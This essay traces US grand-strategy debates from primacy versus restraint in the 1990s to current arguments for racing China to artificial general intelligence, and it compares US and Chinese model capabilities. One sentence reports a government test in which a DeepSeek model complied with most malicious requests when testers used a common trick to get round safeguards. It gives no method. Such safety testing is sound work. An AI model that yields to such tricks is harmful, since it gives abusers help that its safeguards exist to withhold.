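# Primacy, Restraint and the Race for AI Leadership

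## The 1990s debate: four strategies for the United States

American officials and scholars disagree about whether the United States should race China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, may follow. Many who favor racing hold a belief that long predates the technology, that leading makes a country safer.

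An argument over American power developed as the Cold War ended. One camp favored primacy, a strategy of keeping the United States so far ahead of every other state that none would try to become a peer. Others wanted the United States to do less. As Hal Brands recounts in *Choosing Primacy* (2018), a history based on declassified records, Jeane Kirkpatrick argued in 1990 that America should give up superpower status and become "a normal country in a normal time". Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, thought the military budget could fall by as much as half if the Soviet threat kept fading.

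By the mid-1990s the proposals had multiplied, and the political scientists Barry Posen and Andrew Ross sorted them into four strategies. *Competing Visions for U.S. Grand Strategy* (1996/97) describes the assumptions behind each strategy and the armed forces it would need. Posen and Ross wanted to clarify the choice, so they criticised all four strategies without advocating any. They left out economics, saying it needed a separate essay.

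### Grand strategy and the security dilemma

A grand strategy is a state's theory of how to make itself secure: it ranks threats and matches political and military means to them. The political scientist Christopher Layne, in *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (1997), breaks the work into steps. Officials decide which security interests are vital, identify what threatens them, and then choose how to use the country's political, military and economic resources in their defence. Layne adds that these steps do not lead to a single answer, because the choice depends on how officials think the world works. Two people can agree that the United States must be safe from attack and still disagree about whether an alliance with South Korea makes it safer. (Some scholars ask more of the term. *Disentangling Grand Strategy*, a 2018 article, counts prosperity and liberty at home among the ends,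 along with security.)

When one state grows strong, much depends on how others respond. They may balance, by arming themselves or forming alliances against the strongest or most threatening power, or bandwagon, by joining it.

States that want only safety can still frighten one another. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of why this happens. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, he explains that no world authority can enforce promises between states, so a government that is certain of its neighbour's good intentions today must still allow for them to change. It also cannot prove that it will stay peaceful itself.

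Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, thought the dilemma's severity varied. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when being cheated does little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large gains, when each side expects the other to cooperate, and when defending is easier than attacking. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds instead that great powers are always in the dilemma and almost invariably compete because of it. If Rosato is right, a state that tries to stay far ahead should expect its rivals to try to catch up, whatever it tells them about its motives.

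### Is the world fragile?

Posen and Ross traced many of the differences among the strategies to a disagreement about what they called the fragility of international politics. In a fragile world, one setback for the United States tends to lead to worse ones, and one success leads to others, so American activism is both necessary and worthwhile. In a robust world, most shocks die out, so the United States can often safely wait. On their account, the answers to three questions determine which world we live in.

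One question is whether states balance against an expansionist power or bandwagon with it. Suppose a regional power overruns a neighbour. If the surrounding states arm and form alliances, the conqueror meets more resistance at each step and the conflict stays regional. If they side with the conqueror instead, each conquest makes the next one easier, so the aggressor is easiest to stop at the start.

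Another question is whether nuclear weapons make conquest harder. They do if states can easily build forces that would survive an attack and strike back, and if ambitious leaders readily grasp the risk. Then even a strong state gains little by threatening a weaker one that has nuclear weapons. But a leader might instead conclude that a nuclear arsenal protects his own country from punishment, and grow bolder.

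The last question is how much influence American power gives the United States. In the mid-1990s the country produced about a quarter of gross world product, twice as much as Japan, its nearest competitor. But having a large share of the world's resources is not the same as being able to get one's way. Posen and Ross also asked how much money and how many lives Americans would give up for influence abroad when no major enemy threatened them.

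An answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. Someone could believe that the world is fragile and that the United States is too weak, or its voters too reluctant, to keep it stable. Advocates of primacy have a more delicate problem. They argue that America must act because they fear other states will fail to balance against a rising aggressor, but their strategy also depends on those states not balancing against America.

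### The four strategies

| Strategy | Aim | Main premises | Instruments | Forces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neo-isolationism | Defend the American homeland | Oceans, nuclear weapons and balancing among others already keep the country safe | Freedom of action; no standing alliances | Nuclear deterrent, smaller navy, special forces; about 2% of GDP |
| Selective engagement | Peace among the great powers | States do balance, but sometimes too late to prevent a great war | Traditional alliances in Europe and East Asia | Enough for two regional wars at nearly the same time |
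| Cooperative security | Peace everywhere | Peace is indivisible: aggression in one place encourages it in others | International institutions, arms control, joint intervention | Forces for multilateral action, strong in surveillance and precision weapons |
| Primacy | No peer competitor | Only American preponderance keeps the peace, and most states will accept it | US-led alliances, with unilateral action in reserve | The Base Force, with 1.62 million people |

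Most neo-isolationists disliked the name and preferred words such as "disengagement". They argued that nobody had the power to threaten American territory or sovereignty. Russia and China helped to contain each other, and rich states at both ends of Eurasia could contain either. In their view, intervening in other countries' conflicts only made enemies. Middle Eastern terrorists, for example, would have little reason to attack Americans if the United States stayed out of the Middle East. They therefore wanted the United States to leave NATO and let South Korea deal with North Korea.

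Neo-isolationism would be cheap. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee before he became secretary of defense, had drawn up several model forces, and the smallest would cost $231 billion in 1997 dollars, about 3% of GDP. Posen and Ross thought neo-isolationists needed even less than this. They still rejected the strategy as imprudent, because the country would give up a lot of influence for a fairly modest saving.

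Supporters of selective engagement share the neo-isolationists' realist view of world politics as centred on power, but they have less trust that other states will balance against a threat in time. Great-power war had drawn in the United States twice in the twentieth century, and a third such war could be nuclear. They would therefore keep American troops and alliances where the great powers meet and stay out of most other conflicts. It is hard to tell which conflicts to stay out of, since a small war may matter only because of how a great power responds to it, and a strategist often cannot know that in advance.

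Cooperative security is the liberal strategy among the four. Its supporters think that a war anywhere weakens peace everywhere, and they want states to act together through international institutions to deter or reverse aggression. They hope arms control will make fighting rare by limiting the weapons useful for attack and stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Posen and Ross doubted that arms control could achieve this much. An arms control agreement protects its members only if someone detects a violation early and other governments then agree to punish it. States with different interests find collective punishment hard to organise, so a failure of either arms control or collective action puts more strain on the other.

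### Primacy and the 1992 Defense Planning Guidance

Advocates of primacy also worry about the great powers, but they do not trust a balance among them to keep the peace. They want an imbalance in which American forces are strong enough on their own to discourage any challenger and reassure every ally. They most fear the rise of another power equal to the United States.

The frankest official version of this idea reached the public as a leaked draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, a secret document that sets goals and spending priorities for the armed forces. Staff in the Pentagon's policy office produced a first draft in September 1991. A tighter draft, largely the work of an official named Zalmay Khalilzad, circulated in the Pentagon on 18 February 1992. One of its recipients gave it to the *New York Times*, which put it on the front page on 8 March. The National Security Archive's *Prevent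 the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), which includes the declassified drafts, retells the reporter's account that the leaker believed the debate belonged in public.

"Our first objective is to prevent the reemergence of a new rival", the drafters wrote, in a passage reproduced in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992). To that end, they wanted the United States to stop any hostile power from dominating a region with enough resources to generate global power. They listed four such regions: Western Europe, East Asia, the former Soviet Union and Southwest Asia.

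Besides relying on force, the drafters wanted Washington to look after the interests of the other advanced industrial nations well enough that they would see no reason to challenge its leadership. Brands sees this as an early version of a claim that scholars later took up, that a dominant power need not provoke balancing if it runs a system that benefits others. Primacy depends on this premise of the benign hegemon (a hegemon is a state that dominates the rest). If the premise is false, the United States would have to hold down its allies as well as its enemies.

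At the time, there was decent evidence that American power did not frighten other countries. In the Gulf War of 1991, twenty-seven other nations sent forces to join the American-led campaign against Iraq, and the coalition partners contributed $53.8 billion towards a US bill of $61.1 billion. Poland and Hungary were asking about NATO membership as early as the spring of 1990. Countries do not usually pay for the wars of a power that frightens them, or ask to join its alliance. But these were allies, countries that relied on American protection, or small states with bad memories of Moscow. Their behaviour tells us much less about what a large country outside the American alliance system would do once it was strong enough to have a choice.

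The leaked plan drew fierce criticism. Senator Joseph Biden called it a "Pax Americana", and Patrick Buchanan, who was running against President George H. W. Bush for the Republican nomination, saw it as a formula for endless intervention. The White House had the draft rewritten, and in May the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon had dropped the goal of blocking new superpowers, but the changes were mostly to the wording. Lewis "Scooter" Libby, the official in charge of the revision, replaced "rival" with "hostile power" and put more emphasis on alliances. Paul Wolfowitz, the under secretary for policy, assured Defense Secretary Dick Cheney that the new text kept "the substance you liked". Cheney published it in January 1993, in the administration's last weeks, and it received almost no attention.

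Brands sees the Guidance as the culmination of what the Bush administration had believed from the start, rather than a radical departure. He thinks it was, on the whole, a reasonable choice. Layne, who wanted to abandon the strategy, traced the continuity back further. In *From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* he points out that NSC-68, the founding American plan for the Cold War, stated in 1950 that the country would probably pursue the same policy without a Soviet Union. Layne and Schwarz (1993), in *American Hegemony–Without an Enemy*, had already argued that something more basic than containing the Soviets drove American policy. Brands and the critics thus agree that the policy was continuous, but disagree on whether keeping it after the Soviet collapse showed good judgement or habit.

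Scholars had meanwhile begun to ask what primacy was for. Jervis questioned its value in *International Primacy: Is the Game Worth the Candle?* He noted that the question had hardly been worth asking in earlier times, because great powers had nearly always struggled for position. Samuel Huntington replied in *Why International Primacy Matters* (1993) that power lets a state shape its surroundings to suit its interests and values, and that a world without American primacy would have more violence and disorder, and less democracy and economic growth. If Huntington is right, primacy benefits foreigners as well as Americans, which is why his defence and the benign-hegemon premise tend to appear together.

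### Why Posen and Ross thought primacy futile

Although Posen and Ross did not deny the appeal of being so powerful, they thought the attempt to stay that way would fail, and gave five reasons.

Economic and technological capacity spreads, so other countries will eventually acquire the means to compete whatever Washington does, and the lead will become more expensive to hold. The Pentagon's planners had partly recognized this. Their draft of September 1991 called for American forces to stay "at least a generation ahead" in technology, a target that moves each time a competitor improves. Because Posen and Ross set economics aside, they did not estimate how quickly the gap would close. That speed is what matters most to a policymaker, since a lead that lasts fifty years is worth having even if it ends.

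They also expected some states to balance against the United States, however kindly it behaved, but this balancing was slow to appear. William Wohlforth, in an article that the Belfer Center summarises, replied that a world with a single superpower is both durable and peaceful, and that the main danger to it was American withdrawal. Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* answers by distinguishing balancing from the new distribution of power that results if balancing succeeds. Large second-tier states could be working their way out of American control, a practice he calls "leash-slipping", without yet building rival armies. The distinction is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since almost any show of independence could count as balancing. China is an easier case for the sceptics of primacy. Layne had observed in 1997 that the American foreign policy community already understood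 it could do little to stop China from becoming a great power.

Posen and Ross also objected that when the United States insists on leading, it breeds resistance that gradually weakens the multilateral institutions it would like to use. The leak gave a small example. Bush's staff had to prepare him for a meeting with the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, who might have read in the papers that Washington meant to block a German-led Europe, and State Department officials worried about relations with India. The damage was slight and the administration repaired it, so the episode illustrates the objection but does not show that such resistance must do lasting harm.

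A more troubling objection is that primacy encourages preventive war, meaning an attack on a state because of what it may become. If the rise of a peer is the worst thing that can happen, and persuasion and containment have failed, then it is logical to fight while one is still ahead. Governments need not act on this logic. Layne notes that some American officials considered preventive war against the Soviet Union in the 1940s, but the United States accepted a second superpower instead. The idea was still circulating in 1992. A Pentagon paper from that April mentions "disarming capabilities to destroy" just before a redacted passage, and the National Security Archive suspects that the drafters were discussing strikes on other countries' nuclear and similar weapons programmes. Of the five objections, this one depends least on forecasting, because it follows from the aim of preventing a peer's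 rise.

Finally, there is overstretch, the accumulation of commitments beyond what a country can pay for. The historian Paul Kennedy popularized the phrase "imperial overstretch" in 1987. Posen and Ross pointed out that primacy has no natural stopping place, because a little more power always looks safer. General Colin Powell designed the Base Force as the minimum for a superpower, and it cut personnel by about a quarter. Posen and Ross cited an official estimate that even this smaller force would need between $20 billion and $65 billion more by 2005 than the projected 1997 budget.

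Posen and Ross judged that President Bill Clinton's administration ended up with a mixture of strategies. In their view, it leaned towards cooperative security but moved towards primacy as the world proved harder to manage than it had expected, while voters' lack of support for ambitious foreign projects held it back. They thought this compromise could change, and the range of options narrowed after the attacks of September 2001. In *Stability and Change in U.S. Grand Strategy*, Posen (2007) counted three serious contenders. Two were versions of primacy, and the third was restraint, of which he became the leading advocate.

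## Posen's case for restraint and its critics

By 2003 the advocates of primacy were winning the argument, at least in Washington. Posen conceded in *Command of the Commons* (2003) that they had "carried the day". In *A Grand Strategy of Restraint* (2008), he described a consensus among Republicans and Democrats that the United States should stay the strongest military power by a very wide margin, manage security in every important region, promote democracy and fight preventive wars if it had to. The parties differed mainly over international institutions. Republicans distrusted these institutions, while Posen thought Democrats liked them because they expected American power to dominate them.

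Supporters of cooperative security had placed their hopes in institutions and democracy. Those hopes survived, but they now depended on American strength. The alternative, restraint, is also called offshore balancing because it would keep American forces at a distance until local states could no longer contain a threat themselves.

Posen calls the consensus liberal hegemony. He explained the term at Brookings' *U.S. Grand Strategy* (2014), a public debate that followed his book *Restraint*. The strategy is hegemonic because it aims to keep a wide power gap between the United States and everyone else. It is liberal because it uses that power to defend and spread democracy, open markets and international institutions. Posen complained that a strategy with so many projects cannot set priorities, and that this one had proved warlike. He cited a Pentagon briefing suggesting that the country had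 been at war about twice as often since the Cold War as during it.

In *Don't Come Home, America* (2012/13), Posen's best-known critics, Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth, had already answered his earlier essays. They call the policy they defend "deep engagement" and argue that "primacy" is the wrong word for a strategy, since the United States would have more potential power than any other state even if it brought all its troops home. They defend the security commitments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East, but treat democracy promotion and humanitarian war as extras that presidents take up or drop. This distinction matters for the whole dispute because Posen's most damaging evidence concerns the extras.

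### Five claims about American power

Posen begins by arguing that the United States is safe. Oceans separate it from the other great powers, its neighbours are weak, and its economy should remain among the world's top three until at least 2050. He argues firmly that nuclear weapons add to this safety by making conquest harder, because they are small, easy to hide and within the means of a moderately advanced state. He concludes that nuclear powers are "difficult to coerce and impossible to conquer".

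At the Brookings debate, the writer Robert Kagan replied that clever Americans had said nearly the same about oceans and wealth in the 1920s and 1930s, before the country had to send ten million soldiers to fight Germany and Japan. He wanted forces abroad to stop small aggressions before they added up. But his parallel misses the half of Posen's argument that rests on nuclear weapons, which nobody had in the 1930s. Cameron Pringle, reviewing *Restraint* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, objects that Posen dismisses the chance that some kind of defence could change the nuclear calculation. If such a defence worked, much of the case for doing less would no longer hold.

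Posen also claims that allies spend too little because the United States protects them. In 2014 he put recent American defence spending at 3 to 4% of GDP, Japan's at 1% and Europe's at 1.5 to 1.75%, and called the arrangement "welfare for the rich". Brooks and colleagues largely accept that allies spend less, but dispute that this is a problem. They argue that a true free rider enjoys something nobody can withhold from it, whereas Washington can refuse to protect any ally, so they see a bargain in which the United States gains influence in exchange for protection. They add that allies who neglect their own forces leave American military dominance intact.

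Some protected states take risks because they count on American protection, which Posen ranks as a worse problem than underspending on defense. He calls these states reckless drivers. In 2008 he wrote that Taiwan's governing party seemed bent on a confrontation with China that Washington wanted to avoid, and that Israel had used its American-backed strength to tighten its hold on occupied land.

Brooks and colleagues answer that clear cases of a small ally dragging a great power into war are nearly impossible to find. They cite TongFi Kim's finding that states write most alliance agreements to guard against this. They also cite a study by Jesse Johnson and Brett Leeds, covering nearly two centuries, which found that defensive alliances deterred disputes without making the protected states more likely to start them. On Taiwan, the George W. Bush administration made clear that it opposed both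 provocative moves towards independence and an unprovoked Chinese attack. This is good evidence against the fear of entrapment in a war, but it doesn't address Posen's Israeli example, where the harm he had in mind was resentment in the Arab world.

Posen has partly revised his claim that other states would balance against American power. In 2008 he cited as evidence the closer ties between Russia and China in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, European efforts to run military operations without American help, and the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes. By 2014 he admitted that states had balanced less than "people like me predicted". He attributed this partly to the size of the American lead, which he expected to shrink. Brooks and colleagues found no balancing by major powers in the studies they reviewed. They argue that engagement even slows the spread of military power, since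 Washington can press the allies it protects not to sell advanced weapons technology to rivals. Their example is the embargo on arms sales to China, in place since 1989.

China has armed heavily since then, but that alone does not show that Posen was right, because a country growing that fast would probably have built a large military whatever the United States did. His claim needs evidence that American bases and alliances made China arm more than it otherwise would have.

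Posen's argument about nationalism is stronger. He argues that people who share an identity want to govern themselves, and that many will fight foreigners who try to reorganise their politics "at gunpoint". Precision bombing hides this difficulty because it makes force look easy, but it is unclear how destroying targets would produce a friendly government. Occupation requires infantry, and the United States has too few. By 2008, the war in Iraq had tied up essentially all of the Army and Marines for five years, and Iran has nearly three times Iraq's population.

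Brooks and colleagues reply that the complaint about needless wars "essentially boils down to one case: Iraq". By their count, Iraq caused 67% of American casualties and 64% of the budget costs in the wars the United States had fought since 1990. Afghanistan accounted for another 27% and 26%. But together, these two attempts to rebuild a country under fire produced 94% of the casualties and 90% of the costs. The figures support Posen on nationalism. They give less support to his view that the alliance system leads to such wars, since a president can keep the alliances without invading anyone.

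### Command of the commons

Posen's alternative is for the United States to do less abroad but keep command of the commons, meaning the ability to use the sea, air and space whenever it needs to and to stop an enemy from doing the same. With that ability, American forces could leave a region and still return in a crisis. In the Persian Gulf, for example, they would stay over the horizon and give up permanent bases in Arab states. Elsewhere, the Pentagon would arrange quiet access to other countries' facilities instead of keeping large, visible bases of its own.

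In his 2008 essay, Posen proposed that over ten years NATO become a more traditional political alliance and most American troops in Europe come home. Direct financial aid to Israel would fall to zero over the same period, with similar cuts for Egypt. The United States would keep its security treaty with Japan but promise to help Japan defend itself instead of defending it. Posen wanted these changes to come slowly, because a sudden withdrawal could tempt someone to attack before the local states had rearmed.

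According to Pringle's review, Posen thought this strategy would let the United States limit defence spending to 2.5% of GDP, a large cut from the 3 to 4% he gave for recent years. But Brooks and colleagues reported that spending stood at 4.5% in 2012 and that existing plans would take it below 3% by 2017 while keeping every alliance. In *America Revived*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Blackwill gives a 2025 defence budget of $849 billion and a GDP of just over $30 trillion, or about 2.8%. The saving now looks like a fraction of a percentage point of GDP, so the case for restraint has to rest mostly on the wars it would avoid.

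Restraint also has to rest on technology, because it relies on command of the commons, an expensive form of superiority. In 2003 the Pentagon budgeted $56.8 billion for military research and development alone, nearly as much as Germany and France together budgeted for their entire military effort, according to a paper from the MIT Center for International Studies. CNAS's *Contested Commons* (2010) warned that anti-ship missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberweapons were coming within reach of many more states and groups, and would challenge American dominance of the commons.

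Posen himself argued in 2003 that this command of the commons enabled the Bush administration to pursue primacy. Primacy and restraint therefore rely on the same military foundation but differ over how to use it. An advocate of restraint can readily give up bases in Germany, but not the lead in the technologies that let American ships and aircraft move freely.

### When would China be a threat?

The danger for Posen is that a single state could dominate Eurasia and turn its resources against the United States. In 2014 he thought this was unlikely and wasn't sure it would do much harm, but he called it "an experiment we probably don't want to run".

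In 2008 Posen named China as the most likely candidate in the long run and listed the obstacles it faced. Japan had better technology and, at market exchange rates, twice China's share of world GDP (10% versus 5% in 2005). Water separated the two countries, and Japan could build nuclear weapons if China turned hostile. Neighboring India was growing. Posen reasoned that if China was barely competitive with Japan, it was far from competitive with the United States.

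That comparison is out of date. Blackwill's figures for population and income per head imply a Chinese economy of more than $18 trillion, against at most about $10 trillion for Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines combined. But Posen's argument also has a second support that does not depend on GDP. According to a passage Pringle quotes from the book, if China proves powerful and ambitious, "more nuclear proliferation, not less, will be part of the answer", though few American officials would want to rely on proliferation.

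Posen (2018) later proposed a cautious balance-of-power strategy for the United States in Asia in *The Rise of Illiberal Hegemony*. The US Navy would keep command of the sea, so that China could neither coerce its neighbours nor stop American reinforcements from reaching them. The allies would do more for their own defence, and Washington would acknowledge China's fears and stop surrounding it with American forces.

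Not all restrainers think China's neighbours could counter it, even with that help. Brooks and colleagues quote John Mearsheimer, a realist who also favoured retrenchment (cuts in foreign commitments and forces). He expected the United States to play a key role in countering China because the other Asian states were too weak to do it alone. If he is right, the United States has to keep its Asian alliances and the costly forces needed to fight there, and restraint in Asia would look much like engagement.

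### What would happen if the Americans left?

Brooks and colleagues base their positive case on how other states would behave without American protection. They argue that alliances deter aggressors and reassure protected states, which then have less reason to arm in ways that alarm their neighbours. Without American guarantees, the security dilemma returns. Their best example is South Korea, which took its first steps towards a nuclear weapon in the 1970s as the Nixon administration trimmed its commitments abroad. South Korea had arranged to buy a plutonium reprocessing plant from France. In 1975 Washington pressed it to cancel the programme and ratify the Nonproliferation Treaty, and the Korean government indicated that it would restart the programme if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

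Posen accepts that more states may go nuclear. He thinks the United States can slow the process but not prevent it, and that deterrence will work on the new nuclear states. Many restrainers go further and follow the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who held that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious. Brooks and colleagues object that this view relies on probabilities, and their objection is hard to answer. Even if most leaders are rational and most arsenals are secure against surprise attack, exceptions are more likely among thirty or forty nuclear states than among nine.

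They also think engagement costs little relative to its benefits. Two Cato Institute analysts, Benjamin Friedman and Justin Logan, estimated that ending every alliance and bringing all the troops home would save about $900 billion over ten years. Most restrainers want a milder policy, which would save less. Economists have not found that military spending does much to slow growth. American officials also told Ikenberry that alliances help in trade talks, and one recalled that South Korea had accepted repeated American changes to a trade deal it had already signed. These interviews are weaker evidence than the rest, since people who have managed alliances are likely to think well of them.

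The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* gives the restrainers' reply, which is that American alliances will probably fail to prevent conflict where it is most likely and are unnecessary in most other places. They add that the alliances make it likely that the United States will take on burdens it should avoid. This argument requires policymakers to know in advance where conflict is most likely.

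The two sides also draw on different theories. *Disentangling Grand Strategy* traces restraint to balance-of-power realism and its critics' position to hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a single dominant state keeps the international order stable. Restrainers mostly cite the failed occupations and underspending allies since 1991. Their opponents cite statistical studies of alliances, the weapons programmes that Washington stopped, and the long peace among the great powers. That peace is hard to interpret because nuclear weapons and American leadership arrived at the same time, and either could explain it. Brooks and colleagues call retrenchment "a massive experiment", and nobody has tried it in a world with nuclear weapons.

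### Primacy without the liberal mission

Posen's 2018 essay argued that Donald Trump, in his first term, had kept American hegemony but dropped most of its liberalism. Many commentators had expected Trump to withdraw from the world, and some called him an isolationist, but he sent more troops to Afghanistan, bombed Iraq and Syria more heavily than his predecessor had, and introduced a defence budget about 20% larger than the previous one. He also gave up exporting democracy and abandoned several multilateral trade deals. Posen called the result "illiberal hegemony", or "primacy without a purpose".

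Posen argued that Washington had tested the benign-hegemon premise in its liberal form for nearly thirty years. In that time, he said, neither China nor Russia became a democracy, and both built forces to compete with the United States.

Posen also attacked the trillion-dollar nuclear modernisation programme that Trump inherited from Barack Obama. He described it as based on the assumption that American forces must be able to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal before its missiles launch. He argued that this is futile against an equal, since even a few surviving weapons would do terrible damage. The rival would at best spend money to restore its ability to retaliate, and at worst become more willing to fire first in a crisis.

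Trump's second term has produced some evidence on cheap riding. In 2018 Posen observed that NATO's European members were adding just enough money to placate the president while the American commitment stayed strong. Blackwill reports that Trump's supporters now credit him with pushing the Europeans towards spending 5% of GDP on defence, at a time when his administration has cast doubt on that commitment. This fits Posen's theory that allies spend more when they are less sure of American protection, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave the Europeans a reason to spend more.

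Blackwill rejects both older strategies, primacy and restraint. He thinks primacy belongs to a brief period that has ended, because China is already a peer. Restraint assumes that geography keeps the United States safe and that regional powers will balance a challenger in time. He answers that missiles and cyberattacks cross oceans, and that balancing often fails, which is how great empires arise. His account of restraint is harsher than Posen's version deserves. He says its supporters want to rely on diplomacy alone in almost every case, but Posen supported the overthrow of the Taliban and would keep a navy able to fight China.

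Blackwill instead proposes "resolute global leadership", which combines military superiority, a much larger defence budget and close alliances with more diplomacy to avoid a war over Taiwan. He concedes that the United States cannot undo China's rise, but wants it to win the high-technology race, "especially in artificial intelligence", because countries that dominate the leading technologies of an age become or remain its major powers. He says primacists share this ambition, while restrainers want to collaborate with China on high technology, though Posen's essays of 2008 and 2018 do not propose such collaboration.

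## The case for racing China to AGI

Posen and Ross expected primacy to fail partly because technology spreads and rivals balance against the leading power. In 2024, people in and around the AI industry began arguing that the leader in AI might pull ahead so quickly that nobody would have time to copy its technology or arm against it. If its premises hold, this argument would answer both objections.

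### How the argument reached Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that the United States had to build it before China. The same year, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a plan in which the allies would build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then liberalise and share in the economic benefits, or face a stronger, AI-equipped military. The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call this strategy "hegemony". It closely resembles Posen's liberal hegemony.

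In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, called for "moonshot" programmes on the same model.

Joe Biden's administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, according to Transformer partly because officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate for good. Donald Trump's second administration continued the race but measured primacy by market share. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the White House declared a race for "global dominance" and expected the country with the largest AI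 ecosystem to set the world's standards. Trump's adviser David Sacks said America would win if the world ran on its technology, while another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called imminent AGI "a distraction". The pursuit of market share can justify selling China chips that Aschenbrenner would withhold.

In its National Security Strategy of late 2025, the administration rejected global domination as a goal for the United States. It still wanted a version of primacy in a few technologies, including AI, where it wanted American technology and standards to lead the world.

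Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest recent case, using two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington does not act, and China stays a few months behind, adopts AI faster and sells cheap systems around the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would gain from the policies it recommends. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. These interests are a good reason to check their premises, though they don't make either of them wrong.

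### From a small lead to a decisive one

The argument begins with AI doing AI research. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". A lab with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. Its better models then help build their successors, so the next improvements come sooner.

This could defeat the objection that technology spreads. Suppose a follower copies everything the leader does, six months late. If the leader's systems improve tenfold in a year, the follower's are about a third as good. If progress speeds up to a thousandfold a year, the follower's are only about a thirtieth as good, even though the technology spreads just as quickly as before.

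Aschenbrenner turns this into a military forecast. He credits the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year would bring more than ten years' worth of progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improves fast enough.

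He also claims that such a lead would defeat a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. If he is right, Posen's case for restraint loses its main support.

The argument also has an economic version. Researchers at RAND call an early lead in AGI a "decisive economic advantage" when it sustains itself because better AI earns more money when firms deploy it, and that money pays for further improvements. Past some point, followers cannot realistically catch up.

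Balancing would then come too late, because states need years to build weapons and alliances. A rival that recognised the danger only months ahead would have to submit, steal the technology or attack first.

### What the lead is for

Some advocates of racing want a lead so that the United States can slow down for safety when it needs to. Aschenbrenner thinks the country may have to pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to safety research. It could do that with a two-year lead, but he expects that with a two-month lead it would keep racing for fear of China. Once American victory was certain, he would offer Beijing a deal in which China accepted limits on dangerous uses of AI, and the United States shared the peaceful benefits and stayed out of China's internal affairs.

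That offer is an extreme case of Jervis's problem of unenforceable promises, since a state with a decisive advantage need not even fear retaliation. China would have to trust an American guarantee when the United States could most safely break it, which gives Beijing a strong reason to prevent the United States from gaining that advantage.

Anthropic also wants a lead for safety reasons. It argues that a close race would push companies to skip tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best if the US enters them from a position of strength. It also distrusts Chinese labs on safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top labs had published any safety evaluation results. In one government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared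 with 8% for American models.

Other advocates of racing value the US lead over China for its own sake. Bill Drexel, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), warned that even near-equal capabilities would be hazardous because China is an unwilling partner. He wanted the United States to extend its lead as far as possible.

Until someone uses the lead, those who want it for primacy and those who want it for bargaining recommend much the same policies, and Beijing has no reliable way to tell them apart. A lead meant for bargaining could have a natural stopping point, which primacy lacks, but only if its holder decides in advance how large a lead is enough. In Anthropic's good scenario, America's lead is still growing in 2028, and the company doesn't say how large it should be before America begins to use it.

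### How big is the lead?

Chinese models are close behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about four months. The gap is wider in hacking, where *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed ones.

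Labs on either side may be holding back stronger models, so the private gap could differ from the public one. But the public gap is far shorter than Anthropic's 12 to 24 months, and on Raschka's measure it is about half the length of the pause Aschenbrenner had in mind.

The gap has not grown, either. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it was 130 days behind by Raschka's count, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that estimates of the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three while the US was tightening its chip controls. A shrinking gap is harder for advocates of racing to explain than a steady one, which would not refute their case because each month of lead matters more as progress speeds up.

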